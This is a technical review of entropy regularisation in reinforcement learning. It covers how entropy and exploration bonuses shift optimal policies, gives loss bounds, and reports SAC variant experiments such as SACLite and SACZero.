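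They tested the conversions in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The original bonus rewarded the agent for being in squares it had rarely visited in that episode. The agent could collect more of it by turning left and right on the spot, which gave it a reason to delay reaching the goal. In one setting, PPO without any bonus almost never reached the goal within the limit of 640 steps. With the original bonus, it took an average of 60.5 steps. PBIM reduced this to 51.8, and GRM with a ten-step delay reduced it to 37.1. These versions of PBIM and GRM subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, PBIM failed to learn the task. The theorem covers that version too, but it guarantees only that the optimum is preserved, not that the agent will find it.

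This weakness was more severe in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and episodes long. The bonus was random network distillation (RND), which rewards states whose features a neural network predicts badly. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, long enough for PBIM to multiply an early bonus by more than 10¹⁹, and the agent never scored with PBIM. It scored less with GRM than with the unconverted bonus. With PIES it did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero and did not recover.

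Forbes and colleagues (2025) propose action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which adjusts a bonus only when it would change the agent's preferences. ADOPS uses separate estimates of future reward and future bonus. If an action brings less reward than the current policy does on average, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to keep the action's total of reward and bonus below the policy's. If the action brings at least as much reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the total does not fall short. Its guarantee of preserving optimality assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the unconverted bonus. The difference was statistically significant for a version that phased in the correction during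 training (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method).

Applied to an entropy bonus, PBIM would add −α ln π(a|s) to the reward during the episode and subtract the total at the end. Every policy, random or deterministic, would have a net bonus of zero, so the objective would equal the ordinary return. In the bandit, the first step is also the last, so the bonus disappears and the optimal policy always pulls the better arm.

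ADOPS would also favour the better arm, but only slightly. Both arms have a total of 2.313 under the softmax policy, and ADOPS would break the tie by subtracting a tiny constant (10⁻⁷ in the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments) from the worse one. Its proof would need reworking because it compares policies that always take the same action in a state, and for such a policy −α ln π(a|s) is infinite for every other action.

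None of these papers converts an entropy bonus. Behboudian and colleagues worked with expert advice, and Forbes and colleagues converted only visit-count and RND bonuses. A successful conversion might still help exploration, but it would restore the reward-optimal policies and so remove the change that advocates say makes policies robust. A designer who wants entropy only for exploration can already reduce α to zero during training, although the PIES result suggests that withdrawing a bonus can hurt performance when rewards are hard to find.

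### Proxy error or chosen goal

Whether the altered optimum is a mistake depends on why the designer added the bonus. If the reward expresses what the designer wants and the bonus is only meant to help the agent explore, then any effect on the final policy is a proxy error. The agent is optimising something the designer does not value, as in the bicycle example. Forbes and colleagues address this situation, saying that their work mainly concerns cases where the designer knows the reward precisely. PPO is an example of this error when the entropy coefficient stays positive to the end of training and the designer wanted only exploration from the bonus.

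Policy invariance is less useful when the reward may be wrong, because it also preserves the mistakes in the optimal policy. If a delivery robot's reward omits the danger of a staircase, a policy-invariant bonus leaves the robot's optimal route as close to the stairs as before. Adamczyk and colleagues recommend the entropy term for cases where designers do not know the rewards or dynamics exactly. They describe the resulting policies as robust to changes in both, citing a 2022 paper by Eysenbach and Levine. On their view, the soft-optimal policy is the goal, so a conversion that restored the reward-optimal policy would defeat the purpose.

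In inverse reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus can be an assumption about how people behave, rather than an error or a goal. Gleave and Toyer explain that it lets a model treat a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes, so that no demonstration is impossible under the model. One can check this assumption against people's behaviour.

If the bandit's stated rewards are correct, an agent that follows the soft-optimal policy gives up expected reward on every pull and gets nothing in return, even if someone chose that policy deliberately. Only the possibility that the rewards or the environment might differ from what was stated can justify that loss.

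## How much reward the soft-optimal policy gives up

In the two-armed bandit, the soft-optimal policy gives up 0.269 reward per pull at α = 1 and 0.00005 at α = 0.1. In larger problems, the loss depends on the number of actions and steps and on how much worse the other actions are than the best one. A short argument gives an upper bound on the loss for any problem with a finite set of actions.

### A bound for every problem

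Let J(π) be a policy's expected discounted return and H(π) its expected discounted entropy, both summed over all steps. Write π* for a reward-optimal policy, π_α for the soft-optimal one and n for the number of actions. Then

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + αH(π*)

≤ J(π_α) + αH(π_α)

≤ J(π_α) + α ln n/(1 − γ).

The first line holds because the entropy of a choice among finitely many actions is never negative. The second holds because π_α maximises return plus weighted entropy, and the third because entropy is at most ln n per step and the discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ). The loss in return is therefore at most α ln n/(1 − γ). With α = 0.1, four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 13.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is almost 14% of that limit.

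Keeping the term αH(π*) can tighten the bound. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state the tighter bound as α times the discounted sum over steps of the KL divergence of a reward-optimal policy from the uniform one. If two of the four actions tie for best in every state, the bound halves to 6.9. Continuous actions have no such bound, because a policy's entropy can fall below zero without limit as the policy becomes more precise.

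The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, n. Lee and colleagues proved that using Tsallis entropy replaces ln n in the bound with (n − 1)/(2n), which is always less than one half. With four actions the bound falls from 13.9 to 3.75, and with 100,000 actions it falls from 115 to 5. These are worst-case bounds, and the loss in a particular problem can be far smaller.

### Exponential decay in a fixed problem

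Müller and Cayci proved that in any fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, the loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/α) as α falls, up to a factor that is a power of 1/α. Here Δ is the smallest nonzero action gap in any state. Their lower bound contains the same exponential, so the exponent cannot be improved. In the bandit, where Δ is 1, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the linear bound but divides the actual loss by about 22,000.

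The proof follows the soft-optimal policy as 1/α increases. Each action's probability changes at a proportional rate equal to the action's advantage, which is its plain value minus the average plain value under the current policy. As the policy improves, an inferior action's advantage approaches the negative of its action gap, so its probability falls like exp(−gap/α). The probability of the inferior action with the smallest gap falls most slowly, and that action eventually accounts for most of the loss. Müller and Cayci use the linear bound in this proof to show how quickly the advantages approach their final values.

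The two results are compatible because the exponential one holds the problem fixed as α shrinks, while the linear one covers the worst problem for each α. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 faces the same four-action choice at every step, and three of the actions are equally inferior. If they are worse by 1, the total loss is 0.014, about a thousandth of the linear bound. If they are worse by 0.16, the agent chooses one of them 38% of the time and loses 6.0. If they are worse by 0.01, it chooses one of them 73% of the time but loses only 0.7, because each mistake gives up so little reward. The loss is largest when the gap is about 1.6α. Since that gap shrinks with the temperature, some problem has a loss proportional to α at every temperature, even though the loss in each fixed problem eventually falls exponentially.

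The exponential factor in the upper bound may not dominate until the temperature is very low. The bound also contains 1/α raised to an exponent equal to the KL divergence in the linear bound divided by 1 − γ. For four actions, γ = 0.99 and a single best action in each state, that exponent is about 139. If the smallest gap is 1, the exponential doesn't outweigh the power of 1/α until α is about 0.001. The true loss may fall at much higher temperatures, as it does in the repeated choice, but at α = 0.1 the linear bound is the stronger guarantee.

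The smallest gap is also often tiny in long tasks. If a robot heading for a goal worth 1 wastes a step, discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces its return by no more than 0.01. At α = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 makes the better action only 1.1 times as likely as the worse one. A designer who chooses α based on the goal's reward may therefore get an agent that wastes steps on the way.

The exponential rate makes a temporary entropy term more attractive. Müller and Cayci apply it to natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much the policy changes. With an entropy term, the error relative to the soft optimum shrinks like exp(−αηk) after k updates, where η is the step size. A larger α speeds up this convergence but increases the bias, which is roughly exp(−Δ/α). With α proportional to 1/√k, the two balance and the total error falls exponentially in √k, whereas the linear bound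 guarantees only a rate of about (ln k)/k.

### Many actions

If the best action is better than m equally inferior alternatives by a gap of g, the softmax policy chooses it with probability

1/(1 + m exp(−g/α)).

With a gap of 1 and α = 0.1, the loss is negligible when there is only one alternative. With 100,000 alternatives, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, each is still 22,000 times less likely than the best action, but together they reduce the best action's probability to 0.18. The agent then loses, on average, 0.82 of a possible 1 on each decision.

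To keep the total probability of a mistake below 1%, m exp(−g/α) must be at most 1/99. Taking logarithms gives

α ≤ g/(ln m + ln 99),

which is 0.062 for 100,000 alternatives and a gap of 1.

| Inferior alternatives | Probability of the best action at α = 0.1 | Highest α with under 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.218 |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.147 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.087 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.062 |

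The required temperature falls slowly as the number of actions grows, but the error is very sensitive to α near the threshold. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.062 cuts the error from 82% to 1%. A temperature that works well with a few actions can therefore fail badly when the designer adds many more, even though the rewards are the same. The Tsallis version avoids this problem because it gives the added actions no probability.

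For continuous actions, the precision required has the same effect as the number of alternatives does for discrete actions. Suppose actions inside a window covering one thousandth of the range earn a reward of 1 and all others earn a reward of 0. The softmax policy at α = 0.1 then succeeds 96% of the time, but this falls to 18% if the window covers one hundred-thousandth of the range. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, argue that difficult control tasks often need such precision at a few critical moments. For example, when a vehicle drifts off its path at high speed, only a small set of steering and braking commands may bring it back.

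### Many steps

An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time will complete a 200-step task only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰) if every step must be correct. Whether a soft-optimal agent is this unreliable depends on how much reward it loses by making a mistake.

Suppose every step has one right and one wrong action, a wrong action ends the task with nothing, and completing the task pays 1, without discounting. One trajectory succeeds and 200 fail, one for each step at which the mistake can happen. Since the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(return/α), the agent succeeds with probability

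exp(1/α)/(exp(1/α) + 200).

The agent completes the task with probability 99.1% at α = 0.1, 43% at α = 0.2 and 12% at α = 0.3. It is reliable at α = 0.1 because a mistake at any step loses the reward for the whole task, so every action gap is close to 1. To keep the failure rate below 1%, α must be below about 0.101, compared with 0.218 for a single step.

The calculation also relies on the task ending at the first mistake. If the agent could keep choosing between two actions until step 200, there would be 2²⁰⁰ − 1 failing trajectories, and at α = 0.1 the agent would almost never succeed.

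### Rare catastrophic actions

The soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, even a disastrous one, but that probability falls exponentially as the action's penalty rises. An action that is worse than the best one by D is exp(−D/α) times as likely, so it contributes about D exp(−D/α) to the expected loss. Once D exceeds α, making the action worse reduces this contribution. For the robot that decides ten times a second at α = 0.1, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 lengthens the average interval between mistakes from 37 minutes to about a year and a half, and raising it to 3 lengthens the interval to more than 30,000 years. Müller and Cayci's bounds on individual actions have the same exponential form in problems with many steps, although their power of 1/α can again be large.

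This protection depends on the size of the penalty in the reward function. Suppose an action would do damage worth 1,000, but the designer's reward function scores it only 0.5 below the best action. A reward-optimal policy never takes it, because any positive gap is enough. The soft-optimal policy at α = 0.1 takes it about once in 150 decisions, which does nearly 7 in damage per decision on average. For a single decision, the reward-optimal policy depends only on the reward function identifying the best action, whereas the soft-optimal policy also depends on how much worse it scores the others. Designers are likely to misjudge those gaps for rare disasters, which seldom appear in the data they use to set rewards.

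### Deploying the mean or the most likely action

Many practitioners avoid these losses by training a stochastic policy but deploying it deterministically, using the mean or the mode (the most likely action) of its action distribution. Evaluating SAC by its mean action is an example.

Eysenbach and Levine find it "troubling" to defend MaxEnt RL by evaluating a deterministic version of the learned policy. If researchers judge the policy this way, they write, the algorithm probably should not have been optimising the stochastic version. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce stochastic policies without an entropy term, so the need to explore doesn't by itself justify the term.

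One reply is that the randomness helps training. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) studied how the objective varies with the policy's parameters. They found that the shape of this landscape makes policy optimisation hard even with exact gradients. In some environments, a more random policy made the landscape smoother, connected separate local optima and allowed larger learning rates.

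In *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) give a formal example of how smoothness helps. Their algorithm estimates a state's soft value by querying a simulator. For a fixed α, the number of queries needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. They know of no algorithm with a polynomial worst-case guarantee for the problem without entropy.

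Eysenbach and Levine object that a smoother problem is still the wrong problem, and that nobody had explained why its solution should be good for the original one. The linear and exponential bounds show that the two solutions have nearly the same return when α is small, which answers the objection in that case. When α is large enough to smooth the landscape substantially, the bounds may be too weak to help. Anyone who defends entropy as a training aid also concedes part of the objection, because returns measured with the mean action are evidence that entropy helps training, but not that the soft-optimal policy is good to deploy.

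Practical requirements are another reason to remove the randomness. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, note that random controllers often fail to meet standards of reliability, safety and traceability in applications such as driving and industrial plants. They analyse a policy that adds noise of fixed size σ to each of d action dimensions during training. If L measures how much the return can change per unit of change in the actions, switching the noise off changes any policy's return by at most L√d σ. Once the noise is off, the policy that was best with noise is therefore at most 2L√d σ below the best deterministic policy. They construct a problem where the loss is at least 0.28L√d σ, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

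The loss can remain after the noise is removed because the agent learned behaviour that suits the noise. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 10 by a narrow ledge that takes 20 exact steps, or one worth 9 by a safe road. If noise makes it slip on 1% of steps, it crosses the ledge with probability 0.82, so the ledge is worth 8.2 and the robot learns to take the road. If the noise is then removed, the robot still takes the road, although it could now cross the ledge safely and earn 10.

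Less noise during training reduces this loss but slows learning. In Montenegro and colleagues' guarantees, the number of samples needed to reach a target error ε grows as 1/ε³ when the noise is fixed, and a further loss proportional to σ remains. Shrinking the noise along with ε removes that loss, but the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁷, depending on how smooth the problem is, so halving ε takes 32 or 128 times as many samples instead of 8. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to problems with constraints.

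These results do not cover SAC, whose agent learns how much noise to use and receives a bonus for that noise. Montenegro and colleagues point out that the known guarantees for basic policy-gradient methods fail when the algorithm learns its own level of exploration.

Eysenbach and Levine defend MaxEnt RL by arguing that randomness can be useful after training if the true reward is uncertain. Always taking the policy's most likely action in deployment discards that benefit. A designer who justifies the entropy term by the robustness of a random policy therefore needs separate evidence that the deterministic version is also robust before deploying it.

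### When the mode is the right action

In a single decision, the mode of the softmax policy is the best action at any temperature, because a higher reward always means a higher probability. At α = 10, the bandit agent pulls the better arm only 52.5% of the time, but that arm is still the mode. With 100,000 inferior alternatives, the best action has a probability of 0.18, and always taking the mode instead of sampling cuts the loss from 0.82 to zero. The mode is also the best action over many steps if every action leaves the agent with the same later opportunities for randomness.

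When those opportunities differ, soft values can rank a worse action above a better one. The linear bound shows when this is impossible. The soft value of any state exceeds its reward-optimal value by between 0 and α ln n/(1 − γ), so the soft Q-value of an action is too high by at most γ times that upper limit. If the best action's gap over every other action is larger than

γα ln n/(1 − γ),

the mode is the reward-optimal action. With four actions and γ = 0.99, α must be below 0.0073 to guarantee this for a gap of 1. At α = 0.1, the gap would have to exceed 13.7. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the mode is often right at higher temperatures too.

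The mean is less dependable than the mode. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a policy that does each half the time has a mean action that steers into the obstacle. SAC's Gaussian actor usually settles on one side, but it has trouble with narrow targets. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and a reward of 1 requires an action in a window of width 0.002. At α = 0.2, the reward contributes 5 nats, but staying inside the window limits the entropy to about −6.2 nats, so the total is at most −1.2. Spreading over the whole range gets almost no reward but has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the actor spreads out and its mean will usually miss the window. The exact softmax density still peaks inside the window, so its mode would get the reward.

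Using the policy's mean or mode does not help if the soft values themselves favour the wrong action. In a toy problem by Zhang and colleagues, half of the action range leads to a state where a precise next action earns a reward, and the other half leads to a state where every action ends in the same small loss. SAC's mean settled in the half that leads to the loss, because the agent could act at random there without increasing the loss. PPO learned to choose the half that could earn a reward.

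## When later randomness is counted as reward

SAC settled in the losing half of that toy problem because its critic adds the entropy of later choices to the value of the current choice. An algorithm can omit this term and still keep its policy random, so researchers can study the two uses of entropy separately.

### Entropy in the update and entropy in the values

SAC is an approximate form of soft policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The evaluation step sets each action's value to its expected reward plus the weighted entropy of the choices that follow. The improvement step then moves the policy toward the softmax of those values, which keeps the present choice random. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of actions, repeating the two steps leads to the best maximum-entropy policy among those the actor can represent.

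*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls the entropy term in the policy improvement step the entropy cost and the one in the policy evaluation step the entropy reward. The entropy cost, αH(π(·|s)), depends only on how spread out the action probabilities are in state s, so it doesn't favour any particular action. The entropy reward depends on the next state, so it can raise the value of one action above another. PPO's standard bonus is an entropy cost, and SAC has both.

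In SAC the entropy reward enters through the target that the critic learns to predict:

r + γ(1 − d)(Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)).

Here a′ is a new action drawn from the current policy, and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that SAC does not aim to keep an agent random forever, since the Q-value of a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term. But the Q-value includes entropy from every later step, so an action can look clearly better only because the policy is more random in the steps that follow.

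Until 2022 there was little evidence on whether the entropy reward helps. Yu and colleagues found two earlier comparisons. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel tested versions with and without entropy in the values on six Atari games, and judged the version with it "the same or possibly better". Vieillard and colleagues saw no significant benefit on the Atari game *Asterix*, and saw one on a pole-balancing task only with certain settings.

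### When wandering pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent can wander indefinitely, earning no reward but with an entropy of 0.5 nats per step. At α = 0.2, each step of wandering adds 0.1 to the objective, so at γ = 0.99 wandering forever has a discounted value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, the soft-optimal policy avoids the goal.

Delaying the goal by one step reduces its reward of 5 by 1%, or 0.05, and adds an entropy bonus of 0.1, so the agent gains by delaying at every step. Delay increases the return whenever αH is larger than (1 − γ) times the goal's reward, which in this example means an entropy above 0.25 nats. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem worse because it lowers this threshold, to 0.025 nats at γ = 0.999.

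Negative entropy, which is common with continuous actions, has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot earns 0.05 for every step it stays upright, but balancing requires precise actions, drawn from a distribution with an entropy of −0.5 nats. At α = 0.2, each step scores 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and balancing forever has a value of −5. The soft-optimal policy is therefore to fall at once, since that ends the episode at a value of about zero.

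Yu and colleagues call both effects reward inflation. They arise because the entropy reward stops when the episode ends. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every step's reward raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), so it can't change which policy is best. This is a case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in the terminal state, and a constant bonus violates that condition.

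The choice of units for the action can also change whether the optimal policy makes the robot fall over or stay up forever. If a designer changes the range of an action from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10] without changing what the robot can do, the entropy of every policy rises by 2.30 nats per step. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, that adds 46 to the value of an episode that never ends and much less to the value of a short one.

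Yu and colleagues built a small task, SimpleChain, to show the effect. The agent starts at the left end of a row of five nodes and receives −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if that number is at least 0.8. A uniformly random action has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so at α = 0.2 the entropy reward is about 0.14 per step, which brings the total to +0.09 per step. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising during training.

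A perfect optimiser would fail in the same way. An agent that always moves left, choosing uniformly among the leftward actions, has an entropy of ln 1.8, or 0.588 nats. It scores 0.2 × 0.588 − 0.05 = 0.068 a step, or 6.8 in total at γ = 0.99. An agent that always moves right must choose its actions from a range of width 0.2, where its entropy is at most −1.61 nats, so it scores at most −0.37 a step until the episode ends.

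When SAC could adjust the temperature, it eventually reached the end of the chain every time, but it took longer to learn. At α = 0.2, ending the episode becomes attractive only when the entropy drops below 0.25 nats or the temperature falls. Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which reaching the right end didn't finish the episode, so the agent could stay there. SAC then did as well as the variants without the inflated reward, spending close to the maximum of 47 of its 50 steps there.

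The effect also appeared in BipedalWalker, a more natural task. A simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point, and falling subtracts 100 and ends the episode. With a starting temperature of 1, SAC learned more slowly and finished with a lower score than either variant. After 2 million steps of training, Yu and colleagues found the robot doing the splits. It neither moved forward nor fell, so the episode ran to the limit of 1,600 steps and the entropy reward accumulated.

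The robot had started doing this soon after 1 million steps. The entropy reward had mostly decayed by about 1.2 million steps as the temperature fell, yet the robot was still doing it 800,000 steps later. The entropy term can therefore have a lasting effect even when the final temperature is small. The time limit didn't prevent this, because when an episode is cut off, the critic conventionally still estimates the value of what would have followed.

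### Taking entropy out of the values

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACLite drops the entropy reward from the critic's target but keeps the entropy term in the actor's update. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so that it averages zero. On SimpleChain, this removes the average entropy reward of about 0.14, so the −0.05 reward per step gives the agent a reason to finish. Both variants learned the task quickly, even with a fixed temperature.

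SACLite makes a large difference in a one-state example where one action reaches a goal worth 5 and ends the episode, and two others let the agent wait. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a soft value of 0.2 × 0.693/0.01 = 13.9, so the soft-optimal policy chooses the goal less than once in 10¹⁹ steps. If the values contain no entropy, waiting only delays the goal. A softmax over those values chooses the goal with a probability of about 46% at each step, so the agent finishes after about two steps on average. The agent still sometimes waits because a short delay reduces the return only slightly compared with α.

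The main experiment compared SAC, SACLite and SACZero on 26 continuous control tasks. All three tuned the temperature automatically from a starting value of 1 and used the same settings within each task, with nine runs per method.

| Tasks | Number | Can end early? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Fetch) | 4 | No | SAC much worse than SACLite at pushing and at picking up a box |
| Box2D (walking, landing, racing) | 4 | Yes | SACLite did well throughout; a lower starting temperature helped SAC on two tasks |
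| MuJoCo locomotion | 4 | All but one | All three close; SACZero ahead of SAC on HalfCheetah |
| DeepMind control suite | 8 | No | SACLite much better than SAC on three tasks, about equal on five |
| Safety Gym | 6 | No | SAC slower on the goal and button tasks, and over the safety limit on the push tasks |

Reward inflation can't explain the results in tasks that never end, and Yu and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms. One is that the average entropy reward changes during training, so the values the critic has to learn keep changing too. If a policy keeps an entropy of 1 nat while α falls from 1 to 0.1, the entropy part of every value drops from about 50 to about 5 at γ = 0.98, the discount factor they used for the robot arm. The other is that entropy differs between states, which steers the agent toward the wrong ones, as in the toy problem.

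SACZero helps to separate the two mechanisms, because it removes the moving average but keeps the differences between states. It matched SACLite at pushing a box and in the Safety Gym tasks, which suggests that the average was the problem there. In the DeepMind tasks it did no better than SAC, which suggests that the differences were the problem. When picking up a box, it fell between SAC and SACLite, so both mechanisms probably contributed.

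The Safety Gym result is the most worrying for a designer who relies on several reward terms. In these six tasks, the agent had to reach goals while breaking a safety rule at most once in 2,000 steps, and the algorithm adjusted the weight of the safety term during training. After 5 million steps, SAC still performed poorly on the push tasks and hadn't met the limit, while SACLite and SACZero met it in all six.

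SAC had no clear overall advantage over SACLite in any of the five groups. But SACLite still uses entropy, and lowering its starting temperature from 1 to 0.1 hurt its performance on the harder walking task. The experiments therefore support using a random policy during training, but give reason to doubt the value of counting later randomness as reward, as SAC does. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction and say they aren't arguing against the maximum-entropy objective. They also report that SACLite was about as robust as SAC in preliminary tests.

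SACLite has no theoretical basis comparable to soft policy iteration. The convergence proof by Haarnoja and colleagues requires the evaluation step to include entropy, so it doesn't apply when the critic learns values without entropy and the actor maximises those values plus entropy. Yu and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of their results to later work.

### Giving entropy a shorter horizon

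A designer can also keep the entropy reward but discount it more steeply than the task reward. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, train one critic output to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy, each with its own discount factor. Their method, entropy advantage policy optimisation (EAPO), replaces the usual entropy bonus in PPO. With an entropy discount factor of zero, only the entropy of the current choice would count, much as in standard PPO.

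Their motivating example is an agent in an empty 8 × 8 grid that has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The shortest path takes 10 steps, and arriving after t steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/256. When they simply added entropy to PPO's reward, the agent failed in one of two ways. At a low temperature it acted almost deterministically, although several paths were equally short, and at a high temperature it wandered indefinitely. They compared temperatures of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the range between the two failures was narrow.

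Such small temperatures probably matter because the entropy reward accumulates over many steps. The agent has seven actions, and choosing evenly among them gives 1.95 nats per step. At α = 0.004 and γ = 0.99, doing so forever would add at most 0.78 to the return. The reward for reaching the goal is smaller than that if the agent takes more than about 63 steps, which is likely early in training, when it moves almost at random. With an entropy discount factor of 0.9, the same random behavior adds at most 0.078. Choe and Kim found that lowering this discount factor reduced both the inflation and the sensitivity to temperature, and that EAPO learned a nearly optimal random policy.

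Choe and Kim judge entropy rewards more favourably than Yu and colleagues do. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark and tested them on 100 unseen levels. EAPO had a mean normalised score of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for PPO with the better of two entropy coefficients, and it had the higher average in 14 of the 16 games. It also did better during training. The gains were modest on four simulated locomotion tasks. EAPO solved a grid world with a locked door in all ten runs and PPO in three, but the result depended heavily on the settings, and Choe and Kim call the evidence on exploration inconclusive.

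The discount factors help reconcile the two conclusions. In the Procgen games, EAPO discounted entropy at 0.8 and reward at 0.995, so entropy counted over about 5 steps and reward over about 200. An agent there can't gain much by prolonging an episode to collect entropy later. But the Procgen experiments also used PPO and discrete actions, whereas Yu and colleagues used SAC and continuous ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter horizon. Choe and Kim also had more settings to tune for EAPO than for PPO.

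### When precision counts against the better branch

Counting later entropy as reward can also cause problems in tasks of fixed length. In the toy problem by Zhang and colleagues, every episode lasts two decisions, so the agent can't gain entropy by prolonging it. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to the good branch, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other earns −20. A first action of zero or more leads to the bad branch, where every second action earns −1. The temperature is 1 and γ is 0.99.

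On the good branch, the best policy under the entropy term spreads evenly over the safe window of width 0.2 and almost never leaves it. Its entropy is ln 0.2 = −1.609 nats, so the soft value is 1 − 1.609 = −0.609. On the bad branch, the agent loses no reward by spreading over the whole range of width 2. The entropy there is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so the soft value is −1 + 0.693 = −0.307. After discounting by one step, the values are −0.603 for the good branch and −0.304 for the bad one.

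The branch with the lower reward therefore has the higher soft value, but the difference is small compared with the temperature. The exact soft-optimal policy still takes the good branch with probability

1/(1 + exp(0.603 − 0.304)) = 0.43.

The optimal policy under the maximum-entropy objective earns about −0.15 on average, before discounting, while a reward-optimal policy earns 1. SAC did worse because its Gaussian actor can't split its probability between the two halves in the right proportions, and almost every episode ended with −1. The entropy term accounts for 1.15 of the total loss of about 2, and the limits of the algorithm account for most of the rest.

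The Gaussian also made the good branch look worse than it should. Because actions outside the window lose 20, the actor learned a standard deviation of 0.027 on that branch. A Gaussian that narrow has an entropy of about −2.2 nats, 0.6 less than a uniform distribution over the window.

The temperature α determines which branch has the higher soft value. The good branch gives 2 more reward, and the bad branch has ln 2 − ln 0.2 = ln 10, or 2.303 nats, more entropy. The soft values are equal at α = 2/2.303, which is about 0.87, and below that temperature the good branch has the higher soft value. At α = 0.2, the exact soft-optimal policy takes the good branch 99.95% of the time.

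Zhang and colleagues show that one can construct a similar problem for any positive temperature by changing the rewards. With α = 1, the bad branch has the higher soft value if its reward is between −1.30 and 1. With α = 0.2, its reward has to be between 0.54 and 1. A lower temperature can therefore still produce the wrong preference, but it limits how much reward is lost by choosing the bad branch, which in this problem is at most 2.303α.

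### Building the trap into any problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that the toy problem is one case of a general construction. They start with any problem that has continuous actions, choose a state s, and insert a new state between s and each state s′ that can follow it. In the inserted state, one interval of actions leads on to s′ and another leads to a dead end. If the intervals have widths w₁ and w₂, and the actions in them have values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the inserted state is

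α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)).

We can give each action at s any value by adjusting the widths and the reward at the dead end. The soft-optimal policy at s depends on these values, so we can choose a policy π and work backward. If each action has the value α ln π(a|s) plus a constant, the softmax of those values is exactly π. By the theorem, the soft-optimal policy at s can be made to follow any distribution, however bad, while the policy in every other original state stays the same.

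The reward-optimal policy doesn't change either. As long as the dead end is worth less than s′, that policy always picks an action that leads to s′, however narrow the interval. A small extra reward of (1 − γ)V(s′) compensates for the one-step delay. Repeating the construction at every state makes the soft-optimal policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem, while the reward-optimal policy earns as much as before.

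Suppose two routes are worth 1 and 0. The better route begins with a precise manoeuvre, and the other begins with a step where any action works. At α = 0.1, the better route has the lower soft value only if no more than about 1/22,000 of the action range works for the manoeuvre. At α = 1, it has the lower soft value even if about a third of the range works.

A task can contain a trap even if no single control has to be very precise, because the restrictions add up across controls and time steps. If a machine has four controls, and each has to stay within a tenth of its range for three steps in a row, the maximum total entropy falls by 12 ln 10, or about 27.6 nats. At α = 0.1, the lost entropy bonus is about 2.76, which outweighs a reward of 2.7.

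The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how often they occur in practice or how much reward an agent would lose in a particular task. The construction also takes the temperature as given and builds a problem to suit it, whereas someone who already has a task can lower the temperature, as in the toy problem. Each inserted state belongs to a particular next state, so the construction can reverse the order of two actions only if they lead to different next states or to the same ones with different probabilities.

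### Three tasks where SAC lost and three where it won

To find out whether the problem arises in realistic control, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each. SAC had a fixed temperature of 0.2, and PPO had no entropy bonus. PPO did better on the three tasks with the most demanding dynamics:

- Vehicle: a car has to follow a curved path at a constant high speed.
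- Quadrotor: a four-rotor drone has to follow a straight path after a small disturbance.
- OpenCat: a four-legged robot has to walk by controlling eight joints.

The contrast was clearest with the quadrotor. SAC quickly learned to fly the path in a simplified version where the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch. When the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC failed every time, while PPO succeeded.

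SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so these results don't show that entropy caused the failures. SAC reused up to a million past steps, while PPO used only recent ones, and their learning rates, batch sizes and network activations also differed. A comparison between SAC and SACLite on the same tasks would have been more informative, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one.

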